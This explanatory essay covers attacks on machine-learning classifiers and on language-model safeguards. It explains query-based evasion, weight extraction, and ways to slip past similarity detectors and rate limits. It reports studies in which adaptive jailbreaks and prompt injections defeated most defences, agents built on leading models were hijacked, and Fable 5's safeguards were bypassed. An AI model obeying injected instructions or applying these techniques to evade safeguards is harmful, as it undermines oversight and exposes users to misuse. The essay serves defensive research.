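A toy filter receives two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and returns the score $3a+5b$. An attacker who doesn't know the formula sends (2, 1) and gets 11, then (3, 1) and gets 14, then (2, 2) and gets 16. Subtracting the first score from the other two gives the weights, 3 and 5. The same method recovers any linear function of $d$ numbers in $d+1$ queries.

Because a neural network is nearly linear close to any one picture, small differences in score reveal its local gradient. Changing one number at a time would take 3,073 queries for a CIFAR-10 photograph. Attackers usually change all the numbers at once, in random directions. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, give the standard formula:

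$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{f(x+\mu u_i)-f(x)}{\mu}\,u_i$$

Here $f$ is the quantity the attacker wants to lower, such as the gap between the probabilities of the top label and the runner-up. Each $u_i$ is a random direction, $\mu$ is a small step, and $m$ is the number of directions. The fraction measures how steeply $f$ rises along $u_i$, so the steepest directions count most in the sum. On average, the result equals the gradient of a slightly smoothed version of $f$.

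The estimate is poor when it uses few directions. With $m=50$ and a picture of 3,072 numbers, it is typically about 83 degrees from the true gradient. A small step against the estimate still tends to lower $f$ a little, and the attacker can take many steps. Some attacks don't estimate the gradient at all. Square Attack, for example, alters a random square patch of the picture and keeps the change only if $f$ falls.

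In tests by Javeri and colleagues, Square Attack fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier on 99.38% of images within 1,000 queries, and its successful attacks took 112 queries on average. It could change each pixel value by up to 5% of the range, somewhat more than the usual 3%. On ImageNet, where an image usually has about 150,000 values, the same attack succeeded on 99.47% of images and took 134 queries on average. The attacker needs far fewer queries than an image has values because many different changes will fool the classifier, and the attacker has to find only one of them.

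### Finding the boundary from yes-or-no answers

Suppose the toy filter hides its score and only blocks pairs for which $3a+5b$ exceeds 30. The attacker sets $b$ to 0 and finds that the filter passes $a=0$ and blocks $a=16$. The attacker then repeatedly tests the midpoint between the highest value that passed and the lowest that was blocked, and finds that 8 passes, 12 is blocked, 10 passes and 11 is blocked. Further halving closes in on $a=10$. The same search with $a=0$ closes in on $b=6$.

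The points (10, 0) and (0, 6) determine the line that separates inputs that pass from those that don't. If the attacker writes the line as $w_1a+w_2b=1$, the points give $w_1=1/10$ and $w_2=1/6$, which are in the ratio 3 to 5. The attacker can't tell whether the designer used 3, 5 and 30 or 6, 10 and 60, but both filters pass exactly the same inputs.

A linear filter in 100 dimensions has 100 weights and a threshold. Multiplying all of them by the same positive number changes no verdict, so only 100 numbers remain to find. Each boundary point $p_i$ supplies one equation:

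$$w^\top p_i = 1, \qquad i = 1,\dots,100$$

This form works unless the boundary passes through the origin, in which case the attacker can choose a different origin. A hundred boundary points determine the weights if only one flat boundary passes through them all. Twenty halvings shrink the uncertainty about each point to about a millionth of the starting distance, so the attacker can recover the filter approximately with about 2,000 yes-or-no queries. Small errors in the points' positions cause larger errors in the weights if the points lie close to a flat surface of lower dimension, in which case the attacker can collect more points.

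A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and 100 weights with 20 binary digits each contain 2,000 bits, so no method can guarantee recovering them to that precision with appreciably fewer than 2,000 queries. But 2,000 queries is a small number for a computer, and this minimum grows only in proportion to the number of weights.

A network's boundary is curved, so one set of equations will not describe all of it, but an attacker can still measure its slope at a given point. From the toy filter's boundary point (5, 3), raising $a$ by 1 means that $b$ must fall by 0.6 to get back to the boundary, so $a$ counts 0.6 times as much as $b$. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, do the same in many dimensions. They shift one number slightly, then use repeated halving to find the distance $\beta_i$ that each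 other number $i$ has to move to return to the boundary. The weight of number $i$ is proportional to $1/\beta_i$. For a CIFAR-10 picture, this takes about 61,000 queries, with 20 halvings for each number in the picture.

An attacker who wants only a misclassified picture can work with a much rougher estimate of the slope. A typical attack starts from a picture of a lorry and uses binary search between it and a picture of a frog to find a point on the boundary where the label changes. It submits random pictures close to that point, checks which side of the boundary each falls on, and averages their directions to estimate the slope. It then moves along the boundary towards the frog and repeats these steps until it has a picture that looks like the frog but is still labelled "lorry".

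Label-only attacks usually need more queries than attacks that use the classifier's scores. For example, Croce and colleagues ran a label-only attack against a confidence-raising defence with a budget of 10,000 queries per picture, about ninety times the 112 that Square Attack averaged when it succeeded. The comparison is rough because it sets a budget against an average, and because the classifiers and the permitted changes to the pictures differed.

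### Curves, noise and text

Curvature adds fewer queries than one might expect. Suppose that a boundary curves like a circle of radius 1 and that 20 halvings place each point to within a millionth. If the attacker measures the slope from two points far apart, the boundary will have turned between them. If the points are very close, the errors of a millionth distort the slope. The best spacing is about a thousandth, which leaves an error of about a thousandth in the slope. On a flat boundary the error could be about a millionth, and matching that takes about twice as many halvings per point. Having to measure the slope again after moving adds more queries than this, because each measurement holds only nearby.

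Noise makes the attacker repeat queries. If each answer is right with probability $\tfrac12+\delta$, independently of the others, a majority vote over $n$ repeats is wrong with probability at most $\alpha$ when

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2\delta^2}$$

An attacker can be 99% confident of the right answer after repeating a query 15 times if each answer is right 90% of the time, or about 920 times if each is right 55% of the time. A defender who adds enough noise to cause the second case also gives ordinary users wrong answers 45% of the time.

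Text is harder for the attacker to search because words can't be changed gradually, and replacing a single word may change a score greatly or not at all. A twenty-word sentence with ten candidates for each word has $10^{20}$ versions, and a bare refusal gives the attacker little information about which version to try next. Attackers of language-model safeguards therefore rely less on slopes and often have another language model propose new wordings.

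### Copying the whole network

Model extraction means reconstructing a model's weights from its answers to queries. For the linear filter, this meant solving a set of simultaneous equations. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, extended it to networks built from ReLUs, units that pass positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. They treated the network as a cipher whose secret key is the weights. Unlike ciphers, networks are designed for accuracy rather than to resist such queries.

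For example, the one-neuron network $f(x)=3\max(0,\,2x-4)$ outputs zero until $x=2$ and then rises by 6 for each unit of $x$. The kink at $x=2$ shows where the neuron switches on, and the change in slope, 6, is the product of its incoming weight, 2, and its outgoing weight, 3. When there are many inputs, the attacker measures the change in slope along each one, which gives the neuron's incoming weights up to a common factor. After finding every neuron in the first layer, the attacker can compute that layer's output and attack the second layer in the same way.

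Carlini and colleagues copied a digit classifier with 100,480 parameters using about three million queries, or roughly 30 per parameter. This took under an hour, and the copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003. They assumed that the attacker knew the number and size of the layers, could send any input, and received full numerical outputs computed to 64-bit precision.

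It also worked poorly on deep networks. A kink shows where a neuron switches but not on which side it is active, and each unresolved neuron doubles the number of combinations to try. The 2023 paper *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* introduced a method that avoids this exponential search. The method took 30 minutes on a 256-core computer for a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters.

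If the attacker sees only labels, the kinks are invisible almost everywhere, because the label is the same on both sides. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) shows how to find them using the decision boundary between two labels, which is flat except where it bends because a neuron switches. An attacker can follow the boundary by binary search, look for the bends, and work out the neurons from them. The paper applies the method to a CIFAR-10 network with 935,370 parameters.

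That demonstration relied on several shortcuts. The program computed slopes directly from the network instead of finding them by halving, and it assumed the attacker had already copied the earlier layers perfectly. It also skipped sorting the bends by neuron, which would have taken weeks if done naively. The result supports the claim that computing time grows manageably with network size, but nobody had yet copied the network from its labels alone.

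Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, challenged the claim that this kind of extraction takes polynomial time. They trained networks with 20 layers and found neurons that almost never switched on or off. The chance of seeing the rarest switches fell exponentially with depth. An attacker can ignore a neuron that is always off, because it contributes nothing to the output. But a neuron that is always on affects every later layer without ever bending the decision boundary, so the attacker can't find it in the usual way, and leaving it out makes the copy of the next layer wrong. The researchers partly address this by inferring the neuron's effect from bends caused by the next layer. The resulting copy is accurate only while the neuron stays on, which it nearly always does.

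In 2026, Ito and colleagues copied trained networks using only their output labels. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons and about 14,000 parameters. The copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 test inputs, which were random noise rather than pictures. Copying the four-layer networks took about 5.3 billion queries ($2^{32.3}$), and copying the six-layer ones took about 106 billion ($2^{36.6}$). The four-layer attack used roughly 390,000 queries per parameter, about 13,000 times as many as the 2020 attack in which the attacker could see full outputs.

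Other work reduces the attacker's remaining difficulties. *Normal Alignment* (2026) improves the step that determines which side each neuron is active on, and *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) addresses attackers who do not know the network's layout in advance.

Copying a mechanism is thus much harder than defeating it. It took billions of queries that returned only labels to copy a network far smaller than the language models used as safeguards. But about a hundred queries that return scores are often enough to make an undefended image classifier mislabel a given picture.

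### Attacking a substitute

An attacker can also avoid most of the queries by developing the attack on a substitute network. The attacker trains or downloads a network for the same task, uses its gradients to alter a picture, and sends the target only the finished picture. This often works even when the substitute is not an exact copy, probably because networks trained on similar data rely on similar features.

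Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested nine such attacks on 181 image classifiers, using 18 as substitutes and the rest as targets. The attacks worked better when the substitute and target were both defended or both undefended. Against undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers, attacks using undefended substitutes lowered accuracy by 49.20 percentage points more than attacks using the most effective defended substitute. Against defended classifiers, attacks using even the least effective defended substitute lowered accuracy by 4.61 points more than attacks using undefended ones.

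Earlier benchmarks used only undefended substitute models. Fenaux and colleagues calculate that this could understate the loss of accuracy by a factor of up to 3.73. Testing a defended classifier with images made on undefended networks is therefore a weak test, even though the attacker needs only one query.

### What the defender can change

The simplest defence is to give less detailed answers. From most to least detail, a classifier can return its raw outputs, all its probabilities, the probabilities of a few top labels, the top label with its probability, or the top label alone. If it withholds scores, extraction takes far more queries and the gradient formula above can't be used, but an attacker can still search along the boundary. A safeguard that blocks messages can hardly return less than one bit, since users can see whether their messages went through.

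Some services need to return scores, and their operators may add noise to the input or the output. In the tests by Javeri and colleagues, input noise reduced Square Attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 99.38% to 80.52%, and output noise reduced it to 64.09%. If the noise is drawn anew for each query, an attacker can average it out, but must repeat a query a hundred times to reduce the noise tenfold.

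Their own defence, Gradient Confusion, uses a consistent distortion that averaging does not remove. It keeps the top label but replaces the true probabilities $\hat{y}$ with altered ones $\tilde{y}$, chosen to solve approximately

$$\min_{\tilde{y}}\ \big\langle \nabla_x f(x),\,\nabla_x \tilde{f}(x)\big\rangle \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert \hat{y}-\tilde{y}\rVert_1 \le \xi$$

Here $f$ is the gap between the top two probabilities, $\tilde{f}$ is the same gap computed from the altered probabilities, and $\xi$ limits the total alteration. The product is smallest when the slope the attacker sees points away from the real one. Square Attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell to 30.71%, with no loss of accuracy and about 15% more computing time. However, the alterations distorted the scores, by a total of 0.58 on average on ImageNet. This is the total when, for example, a probability of 0.90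 falls to 0.61 and the other 0.29 goes to other labels.

The defence slows the attacker more than it misleads them. Javeri and colleagues report that the visible slope often lay about 50 degrees from the true one. A small step 50 degrees off the best direction still reduces $f$ by 64% as much as a step of the same size in the best direction.

The adaptive tests of Gradient Confusion also leave out its main weakness, which is that it never changes the top label. An attacker who knows the defence could ignore the scores and use only the label, which is the same as the undefended classifier's. This was also true of the confidence-raising defence. One of the adaptive tests averaged ten answers at each step, which doesn't help against a defence that always gives the same answer to the same picture. The other reversed direction when progress stalled. They succeeded on 24.04% and 30.12% of ImageNet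 pictures, no better than the 33.83% that plain Square Attack had reached on the same network under a per-value limit.

Rate limits work against any method that needs many queries, and Fenaux and colleagues regard them as the main answer to query attacks. How much they help depends on the attacker's goal. With one account and a limit of 1,000 queries a day, the attacks above would take roughly this long:

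| Attacker's goal | Answers | Queries | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fool an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier on one picture | Scores | 112 on average | Under 3 hours |
| Recover a linear filter in 100 dimensions | Yes or no | 2,000 | 2 days |
| Fool a classifier on one picture | Labels | 10,000 | 10 days |
| Copy a network with 100,480 parameters | Full outputs | 3 million | 8 years |
| Copy a four-layer network with about 13,500 parameters | Labels | 5.3 billion | 14,600 years |

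A query limit that makes extraction hopeless may therefore barely delay an attacker who wants to fool the classifier once. An attacker with ten accounts would need one day instead of ten.

Account bans specifically penalise blocked queries. On the toy filter, a binary search for the boundary among about a million positions takes 20 queries, and the filter blocks about ten of them. An attacker limited to four blocked queries can choose test points closer to the side that passes and then needs at most 72 queries, so the ban increases the number of queries by a factor of less than four. Bans are more effective when new accounts are expensive or require proof of identity.

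A defender can also look for related queries. An attacker who estimates gradients sends many pictures close to one photograph, and one who uses halving sends pictures that get closer and closer together. The defender can store a compact fingerprint of each recent query and refuse new queries that resemble earlier ones too closely. Ordinary users also send similar pictures, such as several shots of the same dog, so the detector has to tolerate some resemblance.

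An attacker who knows about the detector can exploit that tolerance. Each refusal shows that two queries were too similar, so the attacker can also find the detector's threshold by repeated halving, then take steps just large enough to pass. Larger steps give a cruder estimate of the slope, so the attack needs more queries, but it may still succeed. A detector that stops standard attacks at their usual step sizes has therefore passed only a static test. It also has no earlier queries to compare if the attacker does all the work on a substitute model and sends a single picture.

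## How have safeguards on language models fared under strong attack?

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences for language models with attacks adapted to each one, and reached success rates above 90% against most of them. They released the results in October 2025 and published them at USENIX Security, a leading conference, in 2026. Many designers' own tests had found attack success rates near zero, but most of those tests were much easier to pass because they were static or used a general-purpose search program on a small budget. The adapted attacks succeeded even though text is harder to search than images, which might be expected to help safeguards on language models hold up better than image classifiers have.

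### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

Three of the attackers were programs. One followed gradients, one was a language model that improved through trial and reward, and one searched by varying its more promising attempts. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people in an online competition. For each defence, the researchers chose the attacker they expected to do best. They set no limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence would fail at all, however much computation that took. They also checked apparent successes by hand, because the programs that score such tests are often neural networks, which an attack may fool without defeating the safeguard.

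Some of the defences target jailbreaks and others target prompt injection. The three programs achieved these results against eleven of the twelve:

| Defence | How it works | Threat | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text the model should trust | Prompt injection | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Prompt injection | Above 95% |
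| RPO | Adds a computer-optimised passage to the model's instructions | Jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Prompt injection | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | Prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detectors | Prompt injection | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | Prompt injection | 71% |
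| MELON, design unknown to the attacker | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | Prompt injection | 76% |
| MELON, design known | Same | Prompt injection | 95% |

Data Sentinel, the remaining defence, gives a detector model a secret key and tells it to repeat the key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails, the text has presumably hijacked it. The designers had reported that almost no attacks escaped detection. Nasr and colleagues evaded the detector every time and made the protected model do the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about what they could have achieved against a model with no defence.

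The researchers warn against using these figures to rank the defences. They followed the original designers' test procedures where possible, so the benchmarks and the definition of success vary from row to row. PIGuard's lower figure (71%, against 98% for RPO) does not show that it is the stronger defence, because the two defend against different threats.

The same defence can perform very differently against static and adaptive attacks. A standard set of ready-made prompt injections succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, but adaptive search raised the success rate to over 95%. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported a 2% success rate on the same benchmark, and adaptive search reached 96%. The low figures were accurate only for the static attacks tested.

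### Why the defences failed

The defences that add instructions seem to have blocked particular attacks without changing what the model was generally vulnerable to. Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with these defences and those that worked without them.

Adversarial training worked for image classifiers only when the training program kept computing new attacks. Nasr and colleagues think Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign repeat the older mistake of training on attacks prepared in advance. All three train the model to resist a varied collection of attacks in the hope that it will also resist others, but it mostly doesn't.

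Many of the messages that got past the detectors are not obviously harmful, so a detector could catch them only by also blocking a good deal of innocent text. These detectors already raised more false alarms than the other defences. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful because they are easy to install and stop careless or unsophisticated attackers.

The programs received each detector's confidence score, which is normally hidden from the public, as well as its verdict. The rates above 90% may therefore overstate how often the same programs could succeed against a commercial service that returns only its answer. But the human competitors had much less information and still produced 123 successful injections against the detectors under the strictest test conditions.

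MELON runs the model twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the model takes the same action both times, the instruction to take it probably came from the untrusted text, not the user. The search program had no information about this design but still found attacks that MELON missed, reaching a 76% success rate. Using knowledge of the design raised the rate to 95%, so keeping it secret helped a little.

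On a selected subset of the defences and scenarios, the human competitors collectively succeeded 100% of the time, while automated search succeeded 69% of the time. This comparison somewhat favours the humans, because only one of the hundreds of competitors had to succeed. Even so, the result is the reverse of that for images, where a simple gradient program finds bad inputs far better than any person can. Programs that attack text are still slow and unreliable. One standard gradient attack needs about 256,000 queries to produce a twenty-token attack. A language-model safeguard that has withstood every available program may therefore still fail against a person with time and imagination.

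### Attacks on agents

An AI agent is a language model that can act, for instance by sending emails or running code. Prompt injection is especially dangerous for agents because a hijacked agent can do harm before anyone reads its output. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a public competition to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, helped analyse the results. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts and that every model was hijacked at least once.

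That last finding is weaker than it may sound, because each model faced about 19,000 attempts on average, and a model that failed once in 19,000 attempts would be far more secure than one that failed every tenth time. The models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded. More capable models were not consistently more secure, so a buyer can't assume that the newest model is the hardest to hijack.

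After the competition, the analysts tried the successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. Testers therefore have a practical reason to collect attacks that work on the most robust models. A benchmark made of attacks that worked on weak models will overstate the robustness of any new model that is slightly better than the old ones.

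Jain, Hartmann and Li ran a smaller, more controlled study, *Adaptive Adversaries*, in which three language models attacked three others in 21 scenarios. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could change its approach after each of the defender's answers, while the defender kept no memory of earlier rounds. In the first round, attacks succeeded in only 0–1% of cases, so a test that stopped there would have made all three defenders look almost perfectly secure. Over all 15 rounds, attacks succeeded in 8.3–19.0% of cases.

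It is harder to tell how much of the increase came from adapting. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, fifteen attempts would succeed at least once about 14% of the time, even if the attacker learned nothing. That is close to the middle of the range Jain and colleagues observed. But repeated attempts on one target usually raise the chance of success more slowly than independent attempts would, which suggests that adapting contributed something.

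Their results also show that a model can fail far more often in one scenario than on average, and an attacker who can choose the scenario will choose the one where it fails most. Claude Opus 4.6 gave way in 8.3% of all runs and GPT-5.4 in 11.1%, which Jain and colleagues treat as equivalent. In one scenario, however, Opus 4.6 gave way in 60% of runs, while GPT-5.4 and the third defender, a Gemini model, each gave way in 7%. The study's 945 transcripts work out to 15 per defender in each scenario, so Opus 4.6 failed nine times and the others once each. With so few runs, the true rate for Opus 4.6 in that scenario could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 80%, but even 36% is well above its average.

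Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best of them did alone, and few of these attacks resembled anything in existing benchmarks. Testing with a single attacking model, even a very good one, is therefore likely to miss many of a safeguard's weaknesses.

### Do several layers help?

An attacker on a commercial system may have to get a request past an input classifier, the model's own refusal training and an output classifier. The arithmetic looks encouraging. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of attacks get past both:

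$$0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$$

Attackers, however, look for inputs on which the layers fail together, so the mistakes they exploit may be related. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026), in *STACK*, tested this on a layered system they built from openly available parts. Its input and output classifiers reduced the success rate of three earlier attacks to 0% on a set of extremely harmful requests. An attack designed for layered systems then succeeded on 71% of the same set with only query access to the system. When the researchers developed the attack elsewhere, without access to the target system, it succeeded on 33%.

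The system that McKenzie and colleagues attacked looked perfect until it faced a stronger attack. This resembles the results of Nasr and colleagues, who also defeated combinations of detectors. But McKenzie and colleagues attacked a research system built for their study. A company can spend far more on training its classifiers and can keep repairing them, and the companies that have done this have reported better results.

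### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's safeguards have the longest public record under attack. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. Anthropic trained both on examples that a language model wrote from a "constitution", a list of what the classifiers should block and allow. Anthropic can adapt the system to new threats fairly quickly by changing the list and generating new examples.

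A safeguard system tested publicly in 2025 was designed to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on most harmful requests in a domain, here chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats over seven days. Four obtained harmful answers to all eight target questions, and the test turned up one fully universal jailbreak. No defence in the study by Nasr and colleagues resisted attack nearly as well. But the 2025 system added 23% to the cost of running the model and refused 0.38% of ordinary requests.

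Anthropic then attacked and rebuilt the system several times. Cunningham and colleagues compare four versions, beginning with their own implementation of the 2025 design. They paid outside testers up to $35,000 for a jailbreak, depending on how many of eight questions it got the model to answer. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if the model answered more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

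| Version | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight | Computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier backed by a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
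| A probe backed by a classifier (production version) | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The costs are relative to the first row. If that version added roughly the same 23% as the original system, the production version adds less than 1%. Most of the saving comes from the order in which the parts work. A cheap probe watches every exchange and passes on only the most suspicious 5.5% to a separate classifier. For these exchanges the system combines the two scores:

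$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The combination also catches more attacks than either part alone. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier testers, the probe's scores agreed less closely with the classifier's scores than a second classifier's scores did. An input that fooled the classifier was therefore less likely to fool the probe than to fool a second classifier. Layered systems need this kind of partial independence. However, the test was static, so the testers could not adapt their attacks to the combination.

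The refusal rates include some requests that really were harmful, so false refusals are even rarer. One refusal in 2,000 is a small burden on ordinary users. Anthropic has thus answered the common objection that such classifiers can be made robust only by making them useless, at least for weapons of mass destruction, which most customers never ask about.

The evidence that each version is more robust than the last is less firm. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours' work, and no jailbreak that answered all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues call this the strongest result of the four. But if the production version were as vulnerable per query as the version before it, testers would find about 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries on average, and by chance would find one or none nearly half the time.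 Even at the rate for the oldest version in the table, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. The versions also guarded different models, and Anthropic changed half of the questions and the scale of rewards during the testing.

A more serious limit is that the results depend on who does the testing. No tester in the paid programme found an attack that got the third version to answer all eight questions. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools. So the zero in the table reflects only what those testers achieved under the programme's rules, and the same may be true of the zero for the production version. Davies and colleagues have since automated successful attacks on deployed classifiers, using only the information of whether an input was flagged.

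Attacks that get past the classifiers tend to make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with two attacks on the original design and a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of the questions correctly without an attack, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. An attacker who needs reliable technical instructions may therefore get past the safeguard and still receive poor ones. The large difference between the two attacks worries the researchers because it suggests that someone could find an attack that reduces the model's accuracy much less.

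During development, Anthropic's team found that ordinary bugs in the software around the classifiers could let harmful requests through. Even a perfect classifier can't block a request that a configuration error keeps it from seeing, and even a complete analysis of the network would not reveal that error.

### How many hours it takes an expert

Testers can find at least one jailbreak in every system, so counting jailbreaks is increasingly uninformative. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested more than 30 leading systems, instead measures how long its experts take to find one. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models released six months apart, the later of which took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) reports that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak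 rose from minutes to several hours. The two figures are consistent, since a fortyfold increase would turn ten minutes into nearly seven hours.

This is probably the best evidence that safeguards on language models have improved, because the testers adapt their attacks and work for neither the developers nor their competitors. But it applies only to certain kinds of request. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by AISI's Xander Davies, puts the time at about ten minutes for requests that companies have worked less hard to block. A model may therefore resist questions about biological weapons for hours but easily be made to produce insults. The time also ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours across providers' latest models, so results for the strongest systems are a poor guide to the rest of the market.

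AISI still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Needing several hours of expert work would deter most people who are just curious, and many criminals lack the skill. But a well-funded group could easily pay for that work, and would need to do so only once to get a universal jailbreak that it could use until the provider noticed. The figure also measures only how long professionals take. An amateur might take much longer or never succeed, so it leaves out a real benefit of the safeguards.

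### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Two leading models came off the market in June 2026 because of a reported weakness in a safeguard. Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its classifiers check for requests for help with cyberattacks, and the system passes any request they flag to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's June system card, Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on tests of cyber skill.

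Before the launch, the US government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* still warned that someone would probably find one eventually, and that narrower jailbreaks exist for every safeguard in the industry. Expecting this, the company aimed to make universal jailbreaks very hard to develop and to catch successful attackers through monitoring. It kept customers' data for 30 days to support that monitoring.

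On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not immediately check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order came after the government learnt that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

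Anthropic disputed that this was dangerous. It found that weaker models, including some from other companies, could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. It also said that its classifiers have a deliberate "safety margin", blocking many requests that are probably innocent to be surer of catching harmful ones. On this account, the Amazon researchers had obtained something within that margin, but nothing the safeguards were meant to prevent. The argument is reasonable, and comparing the model with others is the right way to test how much an attacker gained. But nearly all the public detail comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in the outcome. The company also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong".

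The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. That figure comes from a static test of the one technique Anthropic had trained the classifier to stop. The new classifier also causes more false alarms during routine programming and debugging.

False refusals are a much larger problem here than for weapons of mass destruction, because defenders of computer systems ask many of the same questions as attackers. Anthropic lists penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to break into its own systems, among the legitimate work that Fable 5 blocks. Biology had a similar problem. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic launched with a very broad classifier because refining it first would have delayed the model by weeks or months, and later rewrote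 the constitution to allow more harmless uses. The 0.05% refusal rate of the production classifiers therefore doesn't apply to safeguards with wide margins.

By September 2026 Anthropic had released a successor, Fable 5.1, with a wide safety margin because of the model's greater cyber skills. Its system card reports that the classifiers raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, though still more than Opus 5's. It also reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. This differs from the earlier claim about universal jailbreaks, because a universal jailbreak could fall short of critical under a scale like the draft one Anthropic published in the summer. Breadth is only one of four factors in that scale's score. Another is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique, and a jailbreak that a trusted tester keeps confidential can score zero on that factor.

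## What happened to other security systems that relied on complexity?

Long before language models existed, designers of security systems cited their systems' complicated behaviour as a reason to trust them. Some of these systems were small enough that critics could work out exactly why they failed, which is rarely possible with a large neural network.

### Knuth's "super-random" numbers

In *The Art of Computer Programming*, Knuth recalls trying in 1959 to write a superb random number generator, a program that computes each number from the one before so that the sequence looks like the result of chance. He expected a bewildering procedure to give random-looking results, though he had no attacker in mind.

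The program works on ten-digit numbers. The first digit determines how many rounds to run, and in each round the second digit determines which of ten steps to start from. One step squares the number and keeps the middle digits, another swaps its two halves, and another subtracts one from every digit that isn't zero. Knuth wanted the program to be so complicated that someone reading it without comments wouldn't know what it did.

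When Donald Knuth first ran his deliberately complicated random number generator, the sequence almost immediately reached 6065038420, a number that the program turns into itself, and stayed there. From another starting number, it began to repeat after 7,401 values.

Every generator of this kind repeats eventually, because there are only $m = 10^{10}$ ten-digit numbers and each one determines the next. A good rule can visit all of them first. If the successor of each number were a matter of pure chance, the sequence would on average produce about

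$$\sqrt{\pi m/2} \approx 125{,}000$$

different numbers before it repeated, or one in 80,000 of those available. A completely arbitrary rule is therefore a poor generator, and Knuth's was worse still. One likely reason is that several of its steps merge different numbers. For example, one step adds 5,000,000,000 to any number below 5,000,000,000, so 1,000,000,000 and 6,000,000,000 both come out as 6,000,000,000. Every merger leaves fewer numbers for the later steps to work with. Pemantle (2004), in *Cycles in random k-ary maps*, found that arbitrary rules do equally poorly when each value depends on several earlier ones.

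Inspecting the output might not have revealed the problem. An older generator, which only squared numbers and kept the middle digits, produced about 750,000 numbers that passed statistical tests for randomness before it broke down. Knuth concluded that a method for generating random numbers should not itself be chosen at random, and that some theory is necessary.

### Ciphers built on chaos

Designers of chaos-based ciphers had a theory, but it was about a different property from the one they needed. Chaos magnifies tiny differences in the starting point, so they made that point the secret key and expected anyone with a slightly wrong key to get nonsense. Everett (2024), in *On the Use of Dynamical Systems in Cryptography*, counts thousands of papers on such ciphers but finds only one at any of the main cryptography conferences, and another researcher broke that cipher at the same conference.

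The tent map is about as simple as chaos gets. It takes a number between 0 and 1 and returns

$$f(x) = 2\min(x,\,1-x)$$

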